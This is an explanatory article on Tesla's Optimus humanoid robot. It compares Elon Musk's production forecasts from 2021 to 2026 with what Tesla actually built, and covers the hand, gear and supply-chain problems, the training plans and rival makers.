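# Tesla's Optimus production targets and Elon Musk's forecasts for humanoid robots

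## What Optimus is and how its production is counted

Optimus is a humanoid robot that the American carmaker Tesla is developing. It has two legs, two arms and five-fingered hands. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced it in August 2021 as a general-purpose worker for dangerous, repetitive or dull tasks. Tesla wants to use it first in factories, where it could work day and night, stopping only to recharge, and later in homes. By October 2026 Tesla had started building Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California.

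Tesla had no robot to show in 2021, so a dancer in a white bodysuit stood in for one. In September 2022, the first working prototype walked a few steps on stage and waved without a tether. Staff had to bring out a sleeker second robot, built around Tesla's own actuators (motorised joints), because it could not yet walk. A lighter and faster second generation followed in December 2023, with touch sensors in its fingers. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, though people remotely controlled part of this. Version 2.5 came in 2025.

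In January 2026, Tesla described the third generation, Optimus V3, as "meant for mass production" and promised major upgrades, including a new hand, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). Parts of the design were still changing in October to make the robot safe, reliable and long-lasting, Musk told investors, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Tesla also plans to fit a new chip, AI5, with roughly ten times the computing power of the current one, around April 2027. The robots that left the Fremont line in autumn 2026 may therefore differ a good deal from the ones customers eventually receive.

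### Optimus in Tesla's accounts

Musk has forecast that Optimus will eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value, but most of Tesla's revenue still comes from cars. They brought in $20.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 73% of total revenue, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, written for Tencent's news service. Total revenue was $28.05 billion, flat on a year earlier, and operating income fell 56%, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, written for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

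Research and development spending rose 69%, or about $1.1 billion, to $2.76 billion. The increase was larger than the fall in operating income, which was about $0.9 billion. These totals don't show how much was spent on Optimus, because the same budget pays for self-driving software, chips and new vehicles. Tesla also doesn't report separate revenue for the robot. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, noted that the quarterly report gave no figure for robots built or ordered either.

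Tesla more than doubled its capital spending in the quarter, to $4.73 billion, but lowered its guidance for all of 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Lambert (2026) found the change in the quarterly filing and reported it in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*. The guidance covers every Tesla factory and data centre, so the cut is weak evidence about Optimus. Tesla ended the quarter with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, so money is not an immediate constraint.

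### Fremont and Texas

Tesla plans to build Optimus at two sites. One is Fremont, where the robot takes over the floor space of the Model S and Model X, two older luxury cars. According to MarketBeat's (2026) summary, Musk told investors on a January 2026 call that Tesla would stop making both cars and convert their lines, and executives warned that Optimus would not be material to the business straight away. Construction of the Optimus line began once Tesla had decommissioned the car lines. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), its first-quarter report, gives the Fremont line a design capacity of one million robots a year.

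The second site is Giga Texas, Tesla's plant near Austin, which has a long-term design capacity of ten million robots a year. Electrek reported in April 2026 that Tesla expected production there to begin around summer 2027, and that it would eventually make a fourth-generation robot at the plant.

A million robots a year is about half the number of cars Tesla delivers annually at its third-quarter pace. Ten million is roughly the total number of cars it has ever delivered.

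### Five measures of production

Design capacity is the number of robots a line is planned to make in a year once it works as intended. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the million-a-year line at Fremont, and that reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer". The line also needs parts. According to AllMind's transcript of a July call with investors, Musk said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

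Tesla is more reserved about Optimus in its official capacity table than its chief executive is in his forecasts. In the spring, the table listed both Optimus sites as "Construction", with a dash for capacity. The October edition lists Fremont as "Early Ramp" but still leaves annual capacity blank, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) pointed out. The same table gives figures for the car lines, such as more than 550,000 a year for the Model 3 and Model Y at Fremont and more than 950,000 at Shanghai. Even a capacity figure for Optimus would not be a promise of output, since Tesla cautions in a note to the table that actual production rates depend on equipment uptime, the supply of components and other factors.

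Run rate is output over a short period, scaled up to a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reported in September that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week. If that means 500, the run rate is 26,000 a year, or 2.6% of Fremont's design capacity. Full capacity would require about 20,000 a week. A run rate depends heavily on the week chosen, because a factory can have one very good week and then stop for lack of a part.

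Output is the number of robots actually built in a period. Musk's January 2025 forecast of roughly 10,000 robots that year referred to output, and Tesla missed it. Output lags well behind run rate during a production ramp, the climb from a line's first units to its design capacity. If Fremont went steadily from 500 robots a week to 20,000 over one calendar year, it would finish December at a run rate of a million a year but would have built about 533,000. The total would be lower if most of the climb came late in the year. Tesla's executives expect a slow start, and in January they described the ramp as a stretched S-curve.

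Outside delivery means handing a robot to a customer other than Tesla. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* reports that Musk now expects this to begin in late 2027. For cars, output and deliveries stay close together. In the third quarter, Tesla built 464,391 vehicles and delivered 486,532, drawing the difference from stock (Tesla, 2026). Its quarterly table of production and deliveries has no row for Optimus. Optimus output could far exceed outside deliveries for a long time, because Tesla intends to keep many of the early robots. It plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 of them into the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks repeatedly and count towards output but not outside deliveries. Tesla's cars gather training data as their owners drive them, but Optimus has no such fleet, so the company has to build one.

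A robot does useful work when it performs a task that someone would otherwise have to pay for. Practice and data collection do not count, even in a working factory. Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, although the company had been building robots for more than three years. The economic case for humanoid robots depends more on how much useful work they do than on any other measure, and Tesla publishes no figure for it.

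Suppose someone forecasts that Tesla will be making a million Optimus robots a year by the end of 2027. If the forecast refers to design capacity, Tesla is already most of the way to meeting it. If it refers to run rate, the Fremont line would only have to make about 20,000 robots in one week of December. If it refers to output during 2027, it will almost certainly fail, for the reason given in the ramp example. Deliveries outside Tesla would have barely begun, and the robots could still be doing almost no useful work. Anyone checking an Optimus forecast against the record first needs to know which of these measures it refers to, and Musk's wording often doesn't specify.

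### The 2025 pay award

Musk's pay also depends on a count of robots. In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed a share award that could be worth about $1 trillion, and shareholders approved it that November with about 75% support, as Asianet Newsable reported. The award consists of 423,743,904 restricted shares, about 12% of the company, divided into twelve equal tranches, according to the pay consultants Meridian (2025). Musk gets no salary or cash bonus under it.

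To earn a tranche, Musk has to meet two conditions together. One is a level of market capitalisation, the total price of Tesla's shares. Manufacturing Digital's *Tesla Sets out $1tn Performance-Based Pay Deal for Elon Musk* puts the first level at $2 trillion, with the next nine each adding $500 billion and the last two each adding $1 trillion. The top level is therefore $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth about $1.1 trillion when the board proposed the deal. The headline figure comes from taking twelve per cent of $8.5 trillion, which is just over $1 trillion.

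The other condition is operational. There are twelve milestones, four of which count products:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million paid subscriptions to Tesla's driver-assistance software
- one million robotaxis in commercial operation
- one million Optimus robots

The remaining eight milestones are levels of adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with some further adjustments), rising to $400 billion. The first tranche requires any one of the twelve milestones, and each later tranche requires one more. Musk has ten years, until 2035, to meet them.

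Accounts of the robot milestone differ in wording, which could affect which robots count toward it. Verdict described it as the delivery of one million Optimus robots, and Research & Development World as one million Optimus units. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, spoke of "our Optimus and bots" in an interview that Tesla filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If robots sent to Tesla's own factories count as delivered, Musk could reach the million through internal use alone. Otherwise, the count cannot start until Tesla delivers robots to customers. A broad meaning of "bot" might also include machines much simpler than a humanoid.

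The award gives Musk a weaker incentive to build robots in very large numbers than the headlines suggest. Because the operational milestones are interchangeable, he could in principle earn eleven of the twelve tranches without meeting the robot milestone, and only the last tranche requires it. The milestone sets a number of robots but doesn't require them to do useful work. However, losing money on a million robots would make the award's earnings levels harder to reach.

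The market-capitalisation targets matter more for interpreting Musk's forecasts. Part of Tesla's share price rests on what investors expect from Optimus, so a forecast that raises those expectations can also bring Tesla closer to the next target. This is a good reason to check the forecasts against outside evidence, but it doesn't show that Musk disbelieves them. He was making bold claims about Optimus years before the award existed, and as Tesla's largest shareholder he already gained whenever the price rose. The board also built in some protection against short-lived enthusiasm by requiring Tesla's market value to hold up on both a 30-day and a six-month average. Shares that Musk earns vest only after seven and a half to ten years, on condition of continued service.

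The board's main reason for the award was to keep Musk. Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, an independent director, said in a video that Tesla (2025) filed before the vote that the award would "retain and incentivize" him. During the negotiations, Musk had indicated that he might leave if he did not get guarantees about his voting power and pay for past work. The new shares could lift his stake to at least 25%, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Offers Elon Musk an Unprecedented $1 Trillion Pay Package* (2025). To qualify, he must remain chief executive or serve as an executive officer responsible for products or operations. The board also sought assurances that he would spend less time on politics.

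Denholm argued that the award would direct Musk as much as retain him, because its milestones tie his pay to the company's published strategy, Master Plan IV. The board also stressed that Musk would earn nothing without meeting both kinds of condition. To support its case to investors, Tesla (2025) compared the company before Musk's 2018 award, when it had $11.8 billion in revenue and delivered 103,184 cars in a year, with the company later, when it had $92.7 billion in revenue and delivered almost 1.8 million cars. Tesla grew enormously under that award, but it is much harder to say how much of the growth was due to it, because Musk already had a large shareholding and strong reasons to want the company to succeed.

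## Musk's production targets and what Tesla built, 2021 to 2026

Musk announced Optimus in 2021 and began giving production dates within about a year. Tesla has missed nearly all the dates that have passed, often by a year or more. Its eventual goal of a million robots a year has not changed since at least mid-2025.

### The first dates, 2022 to 2024

An early target was to have Optimus "production ready by 2023", according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production* (2026). In 2023 Musk forecast that thousands of the robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025). Tesla missed both targets by a wide margin. Both articles are journalists' summaries written years after the statements, so they are weak evidence of how firmly Musk spoke.

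In April 2024, Musk said that Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025 (Morris, 2024, "Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later", *Fortune*). By 22 July he had pushed back both dates, posting that Tesla "will have genuinely useful humanoid robots in low production" for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026".

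Musk appears to commit to the target in the first half of that post but only to hope for the one in the second. He didn't say how many robots counted as low or high production, so almost any output in 2025 would have met the first target if the robots had been useful.

### 2025: from 10,000 robots to a few hundred

In January 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots that year and that about 1,000 of them would be doing productive work by December, according to a later Electrek article. In March he lowered the production target to at least 5,000. He announced the new figure publicly, according to *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, although Quartz described it as an internal goal. Later articles often give only one of the two figures as the 2025 target.

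Sun summarised an October 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, on what happened next. Staff repeatedly told Musk that the goal was too ambitious, and within a few months Tesla had cut it to 2,000. In the summer they told him they could build 2,000 robots, but that the robots wouldn't be very useful because of problems with the hands. Tesla then dropped the plan to build thousands and went back to working on the design.

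The Information relied on unnamed sources, but Musk's later statements fit their account. If the sources were right, Tesla fell short partly by choice. It could have reported a much higher production figure for 2025 by building 2,000 robots with poor hands, but that would not have brought it closer to a robot that could do useful work.

By late July 2025 Tesla had built a few hundred robots, according to Quartz, citing The Information. In January 2026 Musk admitted that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, where 1,000 were supposed to be working productively. Electrek put the number deployed for learning at several hundred. Tesla has never published a total for 2025. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 900, Tesla built 3% to 9% of its January 2025 target and 6% to 18% of its March 2025 target.

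Tesla had roughly a few hundred Optimus robots in October 2025. On that month's call with investors, Musk said that Optimus robots walked around Tesla's Palo Alto offices day and night and could lead a guest to a meeting room. He also said of production that "it's not relevant if it's just a few hundred robots", according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

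In July 2025, Musk said that production of the third-generation robot would begin early in 2026, and that Tesla could reach a million robots a year in less than five years, which he called "a reasonable aspiration". By October he hoped instead to start mass production by the end of 2026. He also expected to unveil Optimus V3 "probably in Q1", which Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gave as February or March.

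### 2026: a production line, but no annual target

In a post on 20 January 2026, Musk warned that early production of Optimus and of the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, would be "agonizingly slow", but said the rate would "eventually end up being insanely fast" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). In its results later that month, Tesla still promised a V3 unveiling in the first quarter and a first production line before the end of the year (TechYes).

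In April, Musk delayed the unveiling again, to "probably middle of this year". Tesla explained that competitors study its videos frame by frame and copy what they can, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). That explanation could justify a delay of any length. Musk said production would begin at Fremont in late July or August, but declined to give any target for the year because the rate was "literally impossible to predict". Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, and the slowest of them would limit the rate of production.

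Tesla still hadn't shown V3 in July. When an admirer suggested online that the company was staying quiet because production was ahead of plan, Musk replied that production would be "extremely slow at first, as everything is new", Electrek reported. On the July call, he told investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up and that the start of the ramp would be "quite flat and long", according to AllMind's transcript.

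On 21 October Tesla reported that it had started making Optimus on the high-volume line at Fremont. According to Yicai, Tesla described these as its first production-quality robots and said the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, although it would keep changing the hardware. Musk had said in July that production would start "soon", so it began between then and 21 October. Electrek's September report of several hundred robots a week suggests that it began early in that period. Production therefore started either when Musk had forecast in April or less than two months later, which makes his April date one of the most accurate in the record.

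It was also one of the easiest to predict, because by April Tesla was about to remove the old car line and the date depended on installing equipment. Most of the dates Tesla missed badly depended on what the robot would be able to do.

In early October, Schurman (2026) reported in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* that Tesla was aiming for 1,000 robots a week in the near future, a twentieth of the 20,000 a week the line is designed for. On the October call, Musk said reaching the full rate would take at least another year. According to Lambert, he said the late-2027 date for outside deliveries depended on improvements in the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability. 易 reported that he also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

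Musk promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. That gave Tesla until about 21 December.

### The December 2026 timetable

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said that a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) pointed out that this was the same window he had given in October and that he again gave no number of robots. "At scale" could mean the full 20,000 a week or a small fraction of it.

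Some Chinese reports of the meeting give the date as the fourth quarter of 2026, a misprint, since that quarter had only four weeks left. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), from a large Chinese news portal, and EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) both give 2027. *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), from the financial news agency 财联社, gives the fourth quarter of "next year".

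Reports also differ on when the robots will reach homes. Modern Robotics reported that Musk said this could happen in roughly a year. 凤凰网科技 reported that deliveries outside Tesla would begin around the end of 2027 with industrial work, and that homes would follow gradually as output grew. The second report fits better with Musk's statement in October that dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock industrial jobs would come first.

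Two other figures, both from a July 2026 Electrek article, don't belong in the record. The article gave Tesla's stated target for the year as 50,000 to 100,000 robots, but it cited no statement, and Musk had refused to give a target in April. The lower figure may be left over from 2025, when Tesla was aiming for 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Sun. The article also said Fremont was aiming for a run rate of a million a year by the end of 2026. In its January report, Tesla described a million a year as the line's eventual capacity and promised only that the line would start by the end of 2026. Musk also did not say at the December meeting that Tesla would build a million robots in 2027.

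### The dated record

| Date of statement | Promise | Due | Wording | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Optimus ready for production | 2023 | Later summary | Missed; high-volume line started in 2026 | Electrek |
| 2023 | Thousands of robots working in Tesla factories | End of 2025 | Later summary | Missed; none doing useful work in January 2026 | Quartz |
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla factories | End of 2024 | Firm, in paraphrase | Missed by more than a year | Morris |
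| April 2024 | First deliveries to other companies | 2025 | Firm, in paraphrase | Missed; now due around the end of 2027 | Morris |
| July 2024 | Useful robots in low production for Tesla | 2025 | "will have" | Hundreds built, none doing useful work | Morris |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies | 2026 | "hopefully" | Missed; first deliveries now due around the end of 2027 | Morris |
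| January 2025 | 10,000 robots, 1,000 of them productive | End of 2025 | "roughly" | Several hundred, none productive | Electrek |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots | End of 2025 | "at least", in paraphrase | Target cut to 2,000, then dropped | Sun |
| July 2025 | Third-generation production begins | Early 2026 | Firm, in paraphrase | Began in the second half of 2026 | Quartz |
| July 2025 | A million robots a year | Mid-2030 | "reasonable aspiration" | Not yet due | Quartz |
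| October 2025 | V3 unveiling | First quarter of 2026 | "probably" | Missed | AlphaStreet |
| October 2025 | Mass production begins | End of 2026 | A hope | Met, if the first robots off the line count | Sun |
| April 2026 | Fremont production begins | Late July or August 2026 | Firm date, no volume | Met, or late by under two months | Electrek |
| April 2026 | V3 unveiling | Mid-2026 | "probably" | Not shown by July | Electrek |
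| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week | Late 2027 at the earliest | "possibly longer", in paraphrase | Not yet due | Lambert |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | An expectation | Not yet due | Lambert |
| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | An expectation, no volume | Not yet due | Modern Robotics |

### How far the dates have moved

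Most of these promises are hard to compare because "low production", "mass production" and "at scale" have no agreed meaning. The exceptions are first useful factory work and first deliveries to outside customers, which refer to the same event each time.

In April 2024, Musk expected Optimus to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. In January 2026, he said that no robot was doing useful work there, so the delay was already more than a year. The total delay is uncertain. It will be about three years if the first useful work has to wait for the robot Musk described in December 2026. It could be shorter, because Tesla might put Optimus on one simple, repetitive job well before it has a generally useful robot to build in large numbers.

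In April 2024, Musk forecast that deliveries to outside customers would begin in 2025, at most about 20 months away. By October 2026, the date had moved to around the end of 2027, still about 14 months away. Even counting from the end of 2025, that is a delay of about two years, assuming the new date holds. The expected wait had shortened by only about six months over a period of 30 months.

Tesla could still reach its goal of a million robots a year on time, but it is too early to tell. In July 2025 Musk said this would take up to five years, and in October 2026 he said it would take at least one more year. The two statements are compatible, since the first sets a latest date and the second an earliest. A million a year is also the design capacity of the Fremont line, so Tesla can keep the figure unchanged however slowly the line produces robots.

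### How much weight the next date can bear

Musk's near-term forecasts became more cautious in 2026. In early 2025 he gave output figures for the year, but by April 2026 he would not give one. He also rejected the theory that Tesla was secretly ahead, even though that theory could have helped Tesla's share price, on which much of his pay depends. This makes his caution more credible than a routine disclaimer.

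Musk's caution has also made his forecasts harder to check. He never set a production target for 2026, and almost any respectable output in late 2027 could count as production "at scale". The date for outside deliveries is a better test, because a customer will either have a robot by then or not.

The record is a good reason to expect that date to slip too, but it doesn't prove the date will slip or show by how much. If the date kept slipping eight months for every ten that passed, the first outside delivery would come in 2032, but two forecasts are too few to support that projection. The missed targets also aren't independent evidence, because one difficult problem, such as the hand, could have delayed useful work, outside deliveries and the 2025 output together. Solving it could bring all three within reach.

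Tesla has also recovered from missed production targets before. Musk wanted to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate in the summer of 2018, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. That was roughly half a year late. Optimus has already slipped by much more, and Tesla at least knew that a finished Model 3 would be useful.

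## What factory reports, parts supply and rival makers show about the delays

Trouble with the robot's hands may be a common cause of the missed targets. The best evidence comes from two reports by The Information, published a year apart and citing people close to the project. Tesla has since publicly acknowledged much of this trouble but has never confirmed the production figures.

### Two reports from people close to the project

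In October 2025, The Information reported that Tesla's engineers could not give Optimus's hands and forearms human-like dexterity. Tesla had paused production and was stockpiling bodies without arms, according to Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to "Building Humans"* (2026). Engineers had identified the problem by the summer of 2024, about half a year before Musk forecast 10,000 robots for 2025. This timing makes Sun's account that staff warned Musk the target was too high more plausible. The stockpile also makes it harder to determine how many robots Tesla built in 2025, because the total may or may not include the bodies without arms.

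Problems with the hands were probably only one reason for the pause. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper with contacts among parts makers, blamed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries, according to Tom's Hardware.

The second report, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, came out in September 2026 and described Tesla still struggling to make the robots reliably after output had risen roughly tenfold in a few months. According to Lambert's summary, Tesla made a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. The hands were fragile, parts arrived misaligned on the assembly line, and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes.

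Tesla used most of these robots for testing, training and data collection. Some worked in its factories, but only in supervised areas and on tasks engineers had specifically programmed. This may be progress since January, when Musk said none did useful work, but it is unclear whether these robots save any paid labour. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

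Which line made the August robots is uncertain. Lambert places them at Fremont without specifying the line, and Tesla did not announce until October that its high-volume line had started. In September, a fully automated line was still a goal for the end of 2026, when managers hoped it could make over 1,000 robots a week. The August robots may have come from expanded small-batch equipment, or from the first working sections of the new line, with people doing jobs that machines would later take over. The complaints about automated equipment make the new line slightly more likely. The August figure is therefore weak evidence that high-volume production began well before October.

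Several outlets covered the September report, but they add little independent support because the details about hands, suppliers and AI all trace back to The Information's unnamed sources, as Tiarsmith (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*. Tesla gave better support a month later, on its October call with investors. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said that custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue, Lambert reported. The kind of problem is therefore well established, but its size isn't, because an unnamed source may know only one part of a factory and nobody outside Tesla can check "several hundred" against a published figure.

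### Why the hand is so hard

A robot's fingers have to be soft, like human skin, so that they mould to an object and spread the force enough to hold a raspberry without crushing it. But soft material wears quickly, and a robot can't regrow it the way people regrow skin. Musk wants to be sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

The mechanism inside the hand is also crowded. In 2024 Tesla doubled the hand's degrees of freedom, or independent movements, from 11 to 22, according to 박 (2026) in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Tesla put the motors in the forearm, where they move the fingers through a structure modelled on human tendons. This helps explain why the hands and forearms both delayed production. Musk said in October 2025 that they were harder to engineer than the rest of the robot.

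Tesla is now developing a quickly replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building touch sensors into the hand itself, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). If the glove works, Tesla could replace a worn surface without replacing the hand, which could save a lot of money. The research firm TrendForce expects hands to make up 20% to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run, 박 reported. At that share, replacing both hands every month would cost 2.4 to 3.6 times the robot's entire hardware cost each year.

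Each hand also contains more than 100 screws and other small components that workers fit manually, according to Tiarsmith. At 20,000 robots a week, they would have to fit more than four million of these parts. If each took 30 seconds, that would be about 33,000 hours of work a week, or roughly 830 people working 40 hours each. Tesla could hire that many, so manual assembly is more a problem for cost and consistency than an absolute limit on output.

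On 5 December 2026, Tesla's British account posted a video of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, picking up a raspberry and adding a card to a house of cards. The video promoted an exhibition in London, and 박 took it to be a concept video. Even if the footage is real, it is weak evidence of durability, since a hand only has to work for a few minutes to be filmed.

### Gears and 10,000 new parts

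An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joints need gears to slow it down. In a harmonic reducer, a compact precision gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup. The plug presses teeth on the outside of the cup into a rigid ring, which usually has two more teeth than the cup. With that difference, if the cup has 200 teeth, the motor has to turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

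The cup flexes with every turn of the motor, so it can wear or crack, and worn teeth make a limb less precise. The more joints a robot has, the more likely it is that one will fail. If each of 14 reducers independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, about 13% of robots would have at least one failure that month. On the July call, Musk said that when a 70-kilogram robot breaks down, someone has to carry it out "like a body", according to AllMind's transcript.

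Gears are a small share of the roughly 10,000 unique parts in Optimus. If suppliers can deliver 9,999 of those parts for 1,000 robots a week but the last one for only 300, Tesla can finish only 300 robots. Even if each part had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time and in good condition each week, independently of the rest, all 10,000 would arrive that way in only about 37% of weeks. Spare stock would reduce these shortages, but it loses its value when engineers change the design, as Tesla is still doing. The risk of shortages is a good reason for Musk's refusal to forecast output for 2026.

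Carmakers can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already make them. When Tesla buys parts for Optimus, it has to teach the supplier how to make them, according to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026). Musk told the December meeting that manufacturing the robot was at least ten times harder than designing a prototype. On the July call, a Tesla executive said some suppliers were investing in new capacity for memory chips, injection-moulded metal parts and flexible circuits.

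### Robots that have to practise first

Optimus needs better AI as well as better hands, because its AI does not yet carry skills over to new tasks. According to Tangermann, the robots can take days to learn basic tasks despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. Such slow learning is acceptable in a factory where a robot does one job for years, but not in a household, or in a business that expects to give a robot instructions as it would a new employee.

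Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the training plan on the July call. Optimus first learns from workers in Tesla's factories, internet videos of people, and a smaller set of high-quality demonstrations by a dedicated team. Large numbers of robots then practise tasks in the Optimus Academy through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. This stage should also correct for differences between a human body and the robot's. The robots will practise in simulation and in the real world, 凤凰网科技 reported.

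Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and produce training data. At 500 a week, building them would take 20 to 40 weeks. If 10,000 robots practised 16 hours a day, they would produce 160,000 hours of data daily and could match the hundreds of thousands of hours Tesla already has in a few days. However, hours of failed attempts may be less useful for training than hours of expert demonstration.

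Tesla can afford 20,000 robots. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, and Tesla has more than 20 times that in cash and short-term investments. Wear could be a bigger obstacle. If 10,000 practising robots each wore out a pair of hands a month, they would need about 4,600 new hands a week, enough for 2,300 new robots. Tesla was building only several hundred robots a week in August. It therefore needs fairly durable hands before it can run the Academy at full size, and it needs the Academy to make the robots useful. This may explain why Musk expects the hardware and AI problems to end at about the same time, late in 2027.

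### Rodney Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that more data of this kind will produce dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that machine learning's great successes, in speech, images and text, relied on both large datasets and decades of earlier engineering. Engineers had already found ways to capture and encode those signals that kept what matters to people, but nobody has done the same for touch.

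Brooks thinks human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. A video of someone fitting a cable shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or the slight slip that makes the person tighten their grip. If Brooks is right, a robot trained on millions of hours of video of skilled work could still lack the touch information it needs to do that work.

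Elluswamy's plan partly answers Brooks's argument. Tesla will use data from watching people, but robots in the Academy will also learn from the results of their own actions. If they wear sensing gloves, they can record the touch data that video lacks. Brooks's argument is therefore much weaker against this second stage of the plan than against the first, though it still has some force, since Tesla would have to find a useful way to represent touch or show that its models can learn one.

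The results so far fit Brooks's view but don't confirm it. He would expect slow learning, but it could also come from fragile hands or from the unsolved problems with the AI's architecture that Musk admitted in October. Progress elsewhere weakens the idea that the sensors themselves are out of reach. At the CES trade show in January 2026, a robot from the Singaporean company Sharpa picked single cards from a deck to play with visitors. According to 박, each of its fingertips has a tiny camera and more than 1,000 touch-sensing points, about the number of receptors Brooks gives for a human fingertip. But a sensing point is much simpler than a nerve, and playing cards is a narrow task. Handling unfamiliar cables, cloth or fasteners without days of training would be a better test.

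### What 20,000 robots a week would require

Output would have to grow 40- to 67-fold to reach Fremont's full rate of 20,000 robots a week, assuming a starting rate of 300 to 500 a week in mid-August 2026. Reaching the full rate in mid-November 2027, 65 weeks later, would require output to double about every 11 to 12 weeks.

Tesla has increased production at that pace before, but for a shorter time. It reported building 793 Model 3 cars in the last seven working days of 2017 and 5,031 in the last week of June 2018, so output doubled about every ten weeks for half a year. Optimus production would have to grow almost as fast for 15 months, with far fewer established suppliers. If Tesla doesn't reach 1,000 robots a week until the end of December, it would then have to double output every ten or eleven weeks.

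Steady growth along this path would also produce more than 300,000 robots by mid-November 2027. The Academy needs at most 20,000, and outside deliveries would barely have begun. Tesla would have little reason to build so many robots before they were useful, so Musk probably means well below 20,000 a week when he promises production "at scale" by then.

A shortage of harmonic reducers, a type of gear, could stop the growth sooner. A million robots would need about 14 million of them, or six times world output, according to *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人* (肖, 2026), a report on the December meeting. That implies current world output of about 2.3 million a year, enough for 167,000 robots a year, or 3,200 a week, if Tesla bought every reducer and left none for the makers of industrial robot arms. On the growth path above, Tesla would reach that limit around April 2027.

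The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) also gives these figures in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！*, but neither it nor 肖 names the person who provided them. Musk is a likely source, since he spoke at length about parts shortages, but the estimate of world output needs independent confirmation.

Musk told the meeting that Tesla was designing its own "machine that makes the machine". Some of its methods for making gears were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones, at a precision of micrometres, 财联社 reported. If that means ten times as many gears per machine, Tesla could make 14 million a year with about 60% as many machines as the whole industry uses now. That would be a huge but feasible investment. However, the claim covers only some methods, and Tesla has yet to show that the gears last or that it can make them in the millions.

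### How rival makers compare

Some Chinese companies have shipped many more humanoids than Tesla. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that makers worldwide had shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and about 150 from Tesla. These figures predate Tesla's 2026 increase, so they don't show who is ahead now. At 500 a week, Tesla would match AgiBot's 2025 total in a little over ten weeks.

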